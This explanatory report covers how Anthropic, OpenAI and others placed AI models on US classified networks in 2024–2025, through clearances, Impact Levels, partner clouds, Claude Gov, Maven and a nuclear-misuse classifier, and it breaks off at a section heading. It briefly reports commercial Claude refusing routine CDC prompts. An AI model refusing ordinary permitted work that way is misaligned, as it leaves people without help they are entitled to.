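# Frontier AI companies' defense and intelligence contracts and government models, 2024–2025

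## How a private AI company reaches a classified network

Four American frontier AI companies (firms that train the most capable general AI models) began selling their models to US intelligence agencies and the US Department of Defense between 2024 and 2025. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In mid-2025 all four signed agreements to build prototypes for military use with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the Department of Defense ("the Pentagon", which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to contract papers obtained through a lawsuit for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems and signed new terms with the other three.

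Much of what these agencies want from AI involves classified information, and companies can't provide AI on a classified network through an ordinary subscription. The government has to approve the people, the company and the software separately, and then someone has to transfer the model onto the network.

### Secret data and the networks that hold it

The US government sorts classified information by how much its release could harm national security. The release of confidential information could cause damage, secret information serious damage, and top secret information exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is further restricted to compartments, which are open only to people an agency has approved by name. Agencies must also protect a large amount of sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical data on weapons, under the label "controlled unclassified information."

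Classified data travels on its own networks. The Pentagon's main network for secret data, SIPRNet, is separate from the internet, while its unclassified counterpart, NIPRNet, connects to the internet through guarded gateways. A system is air-gapped if it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. People also use the term loosely for a whole classified cloud, although the machines in it connect to others on the same secret network. In either case, a model running there cannot connect to the AI company's servers, and the company's engineers cannot log in from the office.

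The Pentagon rents much of its computing from commercial cloud companies and grades their services by Impact Level (IL), according to how sensitive the data in them may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, sets out the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Impact Level | Data | Who may share the cloud |
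|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including the public |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Government bodies and firms that support them, sometimes other companies |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal agencies and contractors running secret systems for them |

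The guide does not cover top secret work, which follows other rules. For AI companies, the most important boundary is between IL5 and IL6. A press release about a model "at IL5" is about unclassified work, even if that work is sensitive.

An IL6 cloud's entire infrastructure must be separate from the provider's other clouds, and only a provider already under contract to a federal agency may offer one. DISA still expects it to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud, which saves software makers from rebuilding their products for an unfamiliar system. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such cloud, Azure Government Secret. It has three regions more than 500 miles apart and connects directly to SIPRNet, and only cleared US citizens operate it.

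### Clearing the person, the company and the system

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive classified information. The recruitment site ClearedJobs explains in *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* that an employer can sponsor a worker but cannot grant the clearance, and that a worker cannot apply alone. The site's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* reports that in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, secret cases took 109 days end to end, against a target of 40, and top secret cases took 220 days, against a target of 75. A cleared worker may see only the classified information the job requires.

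A facility clearance is the equivalent finding about a company or site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency that needs the company's work, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it. The company must also exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personnel clearances. The government can require the same of other leading figures in the company, or agree to formally exclude them from classified matters. Most of the staff do not need a clearance.

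The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which processes these clearances for the Pentagon, also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* defines this to include a foreign interest's power to direct a company's management, even if never used, provided that using it could endanger classified information or contracts. Some foreign investment is acceptable, but too much influence disqualifies a company, which matters for firms that raise capital around the world. Sponsors also often get the paperwork wrong. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* reports that the agency rejected 53% of sponsorship packages, in figures from March 2023.

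DISA assesses a cloud service and, if satisfied, grants it a provisional authorization at a given Impact Level. The authorization covers only that service, not everything its maker sells. An official at the agency that wants to use the service then weighs the risks of the agency's own system and decides whether to let that system operate. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls its provisional authorization a reusable certification that shortens this later step.

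A company can also run its software on another company's approved cloud and inherit that cloud's security compliance, so it does not have to build a secure data center and demonstrate its physical security. Under DISA's rules, the software still needs its own assessment, and it may lose its authorization if the underlying cloud loses its authorization.

A company whose staff mostly lack clearances can still supply a model to a classified network. The rules bar an uncleared company from classified information but not from selling an unclassified product, such as a trained model, to a cleared partner. The partner can install the model in its own authorized system and handle all classified data that goes in or comes out. Anthropic entered this way in November 2024, when its model Claude became available in an IL6 system that the data company Palantir ran on Amazon's cloud, according to Axios'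 *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*.

The arrangement has limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the lead contractor on classified work must hold a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractors' clearances, even if only the subcontractors handle classified material. An uncleared company therefore cannot lead a contract on which a cleared partner does the classified work. And if the model fails on a classified document, the uncleared engineers who trained it cannot see the document and must rely on what a cleared colleague is allowed to tell them. This gives companies a strong reason to get some of their own employees cleared. OpenAI's amended Pentagon agreement of February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military commands, according to The Intercept.

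### Moving the model to the data

In the ordinary commercial service, a customer's text goes over the internet to computers that the AI company controls or rents, where the model runs and sends back an answer. The company can watch for abuse and cut customers off. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right in its *Usage Policy* (2024) to throttle, suspend or end access for anyone who broke its rules. Data on a classified network cannot be sent out to the company's computers, so the model has to run inside the network.

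The company exports a finished version of the model, mainly files containing its weights (the numbers learned in training), along with the software to run it. The cloud operator or partner checks the files and copies them to the classified network, for instance on inspected storage media or through a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Cleared operators load the weights onto chips inside the accredited cloud, and from then on they start, monitor and repair the model.

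At this point the model has seen none of the agency's files. Agencies usually connect the two through retrieval. A program searches the agency's documents for passages relevant to a user's question, keeps only those the user is allowed to see, and adds them to the model's input with the question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so they don't store any of the agency's secrets. An agency can also train the model further on classified material. The new weights may then reveal some of that material if anyone uses them on a less protected network, a danger that the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls "data spillage." These weights need the same protection as the documents used to train them, and the company may not be able to take them back.

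Each update has to go through the same process. A company can replace its public model overnight, but users on the classified network keep the old version until someone delivers, checks and installs the new one. The delay depends on how quickly the operator and the approving officials work, and on how many suitable chips the cloud company has already installed on the classified side.

Delivery also changes who controls the model. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, the company cannot see them and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument because the Pentagon was defending its exclusion of the company by arguing that Anthropic was interfering in how the military could use its technology. Still,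 the account fits the design of a closed network, where an outside company has no connection for sending commands.

The company keeps some influence. It decides how to train the model before handing it over, and a learned tendency to refuse certain requests remains in the weights. It can also negotiate the contract and decline to supply the next version, which gives it some leverage because the field moves so fast.

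### The contract and the money

The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for the 2025 prototypes. These are flexible contracts, so named because they are transactions "other than" standard contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Most federal buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a large body of standard terms and procedures, but other transactions are exempt from it, as MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) explains. Contracting officials instead write the terms they think the government needs in each case. GAO (2025), the congressional auditor, says this can attract firms that would otherwise avoid military work, but also carries a risk that officials may have less oversight of what a contractor's work costs.

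The Pentagon can use this contracting device only for prototypes that bear directly on the effectiveness of its personnel or improve its equipment and systems. At least one of several further conditions, listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, must also hold. The easiest for a newcomer to meet is that a "nontraditional" defense contractor plays a significant part in the project. This is roughly a firm that has not worked under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules in the past year. Another is that parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

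If a company won a prototype agreement through competition and the project succeeded, the Pentagon may give it a follow-on production agreement without a new competition, under the rules in the Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024).

Each AI company has a usage policy, its own rules on what customers may do with its models. Where the terms of an agreement are negotiable, the company can try to include those rules, and the Pentagon can try to keep them out.

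The "up to $200 million" in headlines is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can pay under the agreement. The amount the government has legally bound itself to pay so far is called an obligation, and at signing it may be a small fraction of the ceiling. The Pentagon can add to it as work proceeds, or stop well short of the ceiling. Official spending totals generally count obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) did so when it put prototype agreements at $2.1 billion for fiscal year 2017, less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract obligations that year. Adding up four ceilings to get $800 million gives the most the Pentagon could pay, which is much less informative about AI spending than total obligations.

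### How the way opened, 2024–2025

Legal mechanisms of this kind existed well before the frontier companies used them. The changes in 2024 and early 2025 were mostly to the companies' own rules.

OpenAI was the first to change its rules on military use. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) that the rewritten policy dropped the words "military and warfare" but still banned using the service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to apply. Felix later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited cybersecurity tools planned with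 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording left room to support military operations as long as the work did not involve building weapons.

The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date but does not mention the military. It describes the update as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service. The current version, in effect since November 20, 2026, is more explicit. It requires OpenAI's review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, still prohibits weapons development, and allows OpenAI to grant chosen partners exceptions to some restrictions.

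Anthropic's usage policy of June 6, 2024 prohibited designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications". But Anthropic added a clause that let it adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate. Under the exceptions described in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or giving warning of military activity. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. The exceptions covered only models at the second of Anthropic's safety levels, which rise with a model's capacity for harm.

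OpenAI removed a prohibition for everyone, while Anthropic granted exceptions customer by customer. What an agency could do with Claude therefore depended on its contract.

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, which noted that the recent leap in AI had happened mostly outside government. To bring that progress into government, he ordered the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had 210 days to recommend changes to procurement rules, including simpler processes for companies without experienced contracting teams. The memorandum also directed agencies that used AI on national security systems to approve it faster. Its call for expedited security clearances addresses the shortage of AI talent within government and does not directly affect company staff. The memorandum also notes that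 American AI relies in substantial part on scientists and engineers who came from abroad, which makes clearance awkward for the industry because personnel clearances are ordinarily for US citizens.

It is hard to tell how much the memorandum achieved. The 210 days ran out in May 2025, four months after Biden left office. The memorandum is better evidence of how officials hoped to obtain frontier AI than of why the 2025 agreements came about.

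Google was the last of the three to change its rules. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications that it would not pursue. An archived copy from February 2024, quoted in Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*, still included weapons and other technologies made mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles and removed that line along with a vow about surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported the next day. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security". It replaced the prohibition with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge case by case whether a project's benefits substantially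 outweighed its risks. Like OpenAI's change log, the announcement does not mention the deletion.

### Nationalization or contract

The 2024 memorandum assumed that private companies would keep building the models and that agencies would buy from them. As the models have grown more powerful, people in AI policy have also debated nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or direct control of a company or its main work. The state might buy or seize the shares, or it might put the researchers and computers under government direction without taking the shares. Under a contract, the company keeps its owners, managers and weights, and sells the state a product or service on agreed terms. The state decides what happens on its own networks and who receives a security clearance.

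Work that requires a security clearance can be done under private ownership, public ownership or a mixture of the two, so secrecy does not settle which a country has. The US government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, but contractors run them. The AI contracts can help show how much of frontier AI work, from running a finished model to training the next one, companies can do under clearance while remaining private.

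## Anthropic: Claude through Palantir and Amazon, and the Claude Gov models

Anthropic got its general-purpose AI models, called Claude, onto classified networks through two larger companies that already had the government's approval: Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Palantir, which had long worked for military and intelligence customers. In 2024 Anthropic first put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. On November 7 of that year, Anthropic and Amazon announced a broader arrangement with Palantir.

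### Who supplied what

*Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, the companies' joint release on Business Wire, describes a system with four layers. The bottom layer is a secure environment that Palantir runs on Amazon's cloud, accredited for data up to the secret level (IL6). The second, inside that environment, is SageMaker, an Amazon service that runs AI models on servers and passes requests to them. The third is the model itself, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. The top layer is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the software that analysts use.

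If an analyst asks for a summary of a week's reports about one port, AIP retrieves the reports and passes them to Claude inside the same secure environment.

Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with IL6 accreditation. Axios noted at the time that firms that already knew how to meet the government's contracting requirements had a head start.

Palantir also held the relationship with the customer. Fortune (2026) describes the company as the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude, and quotes its chief executive, Alex Karp: "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude.) Anthropic set terms of use for its partners, and the partners dealt with the agencies. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's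 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) came in July 2025, with the $200 million award.

The lawsuit has produced the best public account of Anthropic's role in deployment. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only provided the model to the Pentagon or to a lead contractor. The court also accepted that Anthropic cannot see or control a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To improve the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement.

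The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Much of this account relies on evidence that Anthropic submitted, but the government did not rebut it despite having a strong motive to do so.

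The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic its own top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The court's order does not date the clearance, but Anthropic says it began seeking government approvals in 2023, so the clearance is very unlikely to have come before mid-2024. Some Anthropic employees also hold personnel clearances. Palantir and Amazon still ran the classified systems.

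The 2024 release contains little evidence about how well Claude did intelligence work. Its one measured example, in the full text reprinted by TechPowerUp (2024), comes from insurance. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had used 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Intelligence analysis also involves a lot of document reading, but unlike an insurer, which eventually finds out whether it priced a risk well, an analyst may never learn whether a judgment about a foreign government was right.

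### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The release does not mention the Maven Smart System, the best-known military system to use Claude. This software platform came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main company on the project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the platform.

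The platform puts data from many sensors and databases on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude, label possible targets in drone and satellite images, and people check the labels. A user can then pick a target and compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

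AIP is the part of the platform that connects it to language models. In June 2024, Palantir won an agreement to bring other companies' products into Maven and AIP, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group. The November partnership made Claude available in AIP on a classified network. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates Claude's arrival in Maven to late 2024.

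CSIS uses unpublished Palantir documents to describe several of the resulting tools. Maven Threads lets people upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organization's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build and test functions based on a language model without writing code. Another feature helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and includes a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search.

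Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described uses closer to combat to the journalist Katrina Manson. He said language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draw up possible courses of action. He said they could also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models.

So Claude's role in Maven was mostly to work with text and the output of other systems. Defense One (2026) similarly corrects accounts that treat Claude as the whole targeting system. But Claude's role still matters, because a summary or a proposed course of action can influence which target a commander chooses.

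It is harder to establish how much Claude improved the work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That result, which CSIS quotes from an earlier assessment, comes largely from before Claude was added to the platform. An unnamed official in Manson's book said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. It is hard to rely much on that estimate without knowing how the official measured the gain or which models were involved.

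Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would have passed 40,000 by the end of 2025. An unknown share of these users used the Claude features.

The commercial version of AIP offers customers models from different companies, but few models were available on classified networks, and Anthropic's models ran Maven's language features throughout this period. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (The Star, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that Maven had multiple prompts and workflows made with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that adding others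 to classified systems took a lot of work.

Official confirmation that Claude was in Maven came mainly when the Pentagon started removing it. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marines would not use Claude models in Maven under new department guidance.

### Claude Gov

The 2024 partnership used versions of Claude that Anthropic also sold to businesses. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had already been using these models for about three months through partners' platforms. Anthropic describes the version for classified networks as fine-tuned, meaning that it trained an existing model further for a narrower purpose.

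Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less often than its other models when working with classified material. It also says the models are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, using languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. Only people who work in classified environments may use Claude Gov.

The first change matters because commercial AI models refuse some requests that would be routine in a government office. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An intelligence agency would encounter such refusals more often, since its analysts regularly read about weapons and attacks.

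But refusals also protect against misuse, and Claude Gov has fewer other protections as well. The commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The court found that Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score. This safeguard cannot stop or change an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Someone inside the government or at a cleared contractor would have to notice if an agency misused the model.

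The court's order establishes that Claude Gov exists and that the Pentagon used it and tested new models before approving them. Anthropic is the only source for the four improvements. Its announcement gave no figures for them and did not name the languages or the commercial model Claude Gov was based on. The company said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models but gave no results. Anthropic publishes long testing reports, known as system cards, for its commercial models, but neither the company nor the government appears to have published an evaluation of any Claude Gov model.

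Secrecy explains some of this. A test built from real intelligence reports would be classified, and a list of the languages in which a model performs badly could help an adversary. It is less clear why Anthropic could not publish the model's scores on public tests or how often it refuses ordinary requests.

Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the Claude Gov models, but it did not name a classification level. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could operate in top secret environments. That claim depends on one unnamed source, though it is consistent with Anthropic's top secret facility clearance. Clearing a company and authorizing a system are separate decisions.

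Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to provide custom models for national security customers. CSIS agrees on the first point. The second depends on what counts as a custom model, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT Gov, a specialized version of its chatbot, earlier in 2025 (FedScoop, *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*).

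Claude Gov is easy to confuse with Anthropic's other government products. Most of those handle unclassified data and come under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the government's process for approving cloud services. FedRAMP's strictest level is "High." The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* and an Anthropic help page.

| Product | Main users | Approved for |
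|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | National security agencies | Classified environments on Amazon's cloud |
| Claude for Government | Agencies and contractors | Unclassified data up to FedRAMP High |
| Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud | Agencies that build their own software | Unclassified data up to FedRAMP High and IL5 |
| Claude Enterprise | Businesses, and most state and local government uses | Ordinary business data |

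In its order, the court says an August 2025 deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, brought "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government. The court probably meant Claude for Government, since Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to classified environments.

### What the government could do with Claude

Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis kept its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

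The two remaining limits barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic describes as fighting without human oversight. The court found that the terms for the Pentagon had always contained both limits.

It is unclear when Anthropic loosened its other restrictions. The 2024 terms are hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, where users choose targets and order strikes. Palantir's contract may already have allowed more than the public exceptions did. Or the companies may have thought that analyzing information for a strike was different from using a weapon, as long as a person made the decision. It is impossible to tell which without the contract.

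The limit on surveillance also affected civilian agencies. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that Anthropic's policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance and had fewer exceptions than its competitors' policies. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", so an agency with a valid legal order might be allowed to do monitoring under OpenAI's terms that Anthropic's terms prohibited.

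All these terms were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The public record cannot show whether the Pentagon kept to them. Anthropic says the Pentagon raised no concerns about them while working under the policy.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, and this disagreement led to their break in 2026.

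### The nuclear laboratories

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic in two ways, one of which was an ordinary software deployment. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons and does a wide range of other research, expanded Claude for Enterprise to its entire staff. Anthropic put the number at "about 10,000" people when it announced the expansion and at "over 10,000" the following week. Both figures count people with access, and the company did not report how many used it.

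The expansion followed a pilot and an event in March at which about 3,200 laboratory employees saw or tried the technology. Anthropic listed uses such as fusion research, analysis of 3D-printing data and modeling radioactive or chemical releases into the air. It also mentioned "nuclear deterrence" and teams that might work on both classified and unclassified projects, which could give the impression that Claude was working on weapons secrets.

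FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* indicates that Livermore, a weapons laboratory, bought a commercial product for its unclassified work. The lab was to get a FedRAMP High version, for unclassified data that needed that level of protection, once the government had approved it. The Pentagon and the General Services Administration had approved Claude at FedRAMP High in June, but that approval probably covered the models on partners' clouds and not the application Livermore was waiting for.

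In April 2024, seven months before the Palantir partnership, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, began testing whether people could use Claude 3 Sonnet to help make nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The specialists later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

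A private company can't easily run this kind of test alone. To judge whether an answer would help a bomb-maker, a tester has to know which facts are secret and important, and Anthropic's safety staff ordinarily may not know them. NNSA could ask the questions and assess the answers inside its own secure system.

After a year of testing, the agency turned some of what it had learned into a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

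To test the classifier without exchanging secrets or customers' conversations, Anthropic and NNSA then used artificial prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 from examples NNSA had supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

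In results Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80.

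This matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. If one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics is dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flags even 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms for each dangerous one.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish detection or error rates for real traffic, so it is hard to say how well the classifier works outside the artificial test.

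Anthropic said it would share the method with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The classifier monitors Anthropic's own service, not the classified networks.

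## OpenAI: Microsoft's government clouds, ChatGPT Gov and Los Alamos

OpenAI's models reached national security agencies by three routes. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put them in its government clouds, including those for secret and top secret work. In January 2025, OpenAI began selling agencies ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot. Two days later, it announced that it would install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs.

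### GPT-4 in Microsoft's classified clouds

In May 2024 Microsoft deployed GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, in an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies to use on top secret material. A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg (Manson, 2024) that no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. Anthropic made a similar claim about its model tests related to nuclear weapons, which had begun in a top secret environment a month earlier.

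McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that the work took Microsoft 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft must therefore have started around November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT and several months before GPT-4 came out. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief in charge of the project, said the danger was that a model might learn from an analyst's questions and later reveal them to someone else. The questions could not leave this network, which only the US government could access.

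Microsoft did nearly all of this work. OpenAI trained the model and licensed it to Microsoft, which sells access through Azure OpenAI, a service on its Azure cloud. Microsoft runs the service on its own computers, and customers' requests do not go to OpenAI. Microsoft also obtained the government's approvals for the service, so OpenAI needed no facility clearance of its own.

| Date | Data that Azure OpenAI could handle | Approval |
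|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Unclassified, up to FedRAMP High | FedRAMP |
| September 2024 | Unclassified, up to IL5 | DISA |
| January 2025 | Top secret | Intelligence agencies' rules (ICD 503) |
| Early February 2025 | Secret (IL6) | DISA |

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) is the source for the first two dates, and Microsoft (2025) is the source for the last. By April 2025, Microsoft was advertising the service for every classification level.

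Top secret approval could come before secret approval because different officials decide each one. DISA authorizes clouds for the Pentagon's secret data, while top secret clouds for intelligence work come under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rules for managing the risks of computer systems. The top secret approval came eight months after Microsoft deployed GPT-4, so agencies were probably only testing the model for much of 2024.

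DefenseScoop reported that by January 2025 the service had moved to GPT-4o, a newer model that also works with images. Microsoft got 26 products, including this one, approved for its top secret cloud at the same time. Another, Azure Machine Learning, lets agencies run and retrain open-source models or build their own language models, according to Microsoft (2025). An agency with top secret data could therefore use Microsoft's cloud without using OpenAI's models.

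These dates complicate Amodei's statement that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. GPT-4 was in a top secret cloud six months before the Palantir partnership put Claude in an IL6 cloud. Amodei's claim holds up better if it refers to systems with full approval, since Claude entered an environment that already had IL6 accreditation, while Azure OpenAI got its classified approvals only in early 2025. The claim could also rest on the fact that Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed GPT-4, but Claude was likewise in systems run by other companies, Palantir and Amazon.

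Approved models could still go unused. In 2026, Emil Michael complained that the Pentagon had depended on one AI vendor, although OpenAI's models had become available to it for secret data through Microsoft a year earlier. Someone still had to connect those models to the software military staff used, and the Maven Smart System's prompts and workflows were made for Claude. Microsoft has not published figures on how many analysts used its classified service.

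### ChatGPT Gov and OpenAI for Government

ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's first product for direct sale to the government, handled unclassified work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (January 28, 2025) presented it as an easier way for agencies to get the company's frontier models. More than 90,000 federal, state and local government employees had already sent over 18 million messages to the ordinary chatbot since 2024, according to OpenAI figures in Thurrott's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Gov for Government Agencies*. That averages about 200 messages each in a little over a year, or roughly four a week, which suggests that many used it only occasionally.

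An agency installs ChatGPT Gov in its own part of Microsoft's cloud. Andrews (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Gov launches for US government agencies* that it can choose the commercial cloud or Azure Government, a separate cloud for public bodies. GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov* describes this as hosting the models "on premises", but the computers still belong to Microsoft. The agency manages the users and security settings, and its staff can enter sensitive, non-public information and share conversations with one another.

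ChatGPT Gov was a new way to deliver GPT-4o, a model OpenAI also sold to businesses, and OpenAI's usage policies still applied. Its use of an existing model supports Anthropic's claim to have built the first custom models for national security customers, at least among products the companies have made public.

In June 2025 OpenAI combined its public-sector work in a program called OpenAI for Government, which included ChatGPT Gov, the work with the national laboratories and projects with agencies such as NASA and the Treasury. The program's first Pentagon agreement was the $200 million award from the CDAO. OpenAI said it would also offer custom models for national security on a limited basis. Anthropic had announced Claude Gov less than two weeks earlier and had at least listed how it differed from the commercial models. OpenAI gave no such list and didn't name a custom model, so it is unclear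 whether one existed at the time or whether the company was inviting agencies to ask for one.

### A model on the Venado supercomputer

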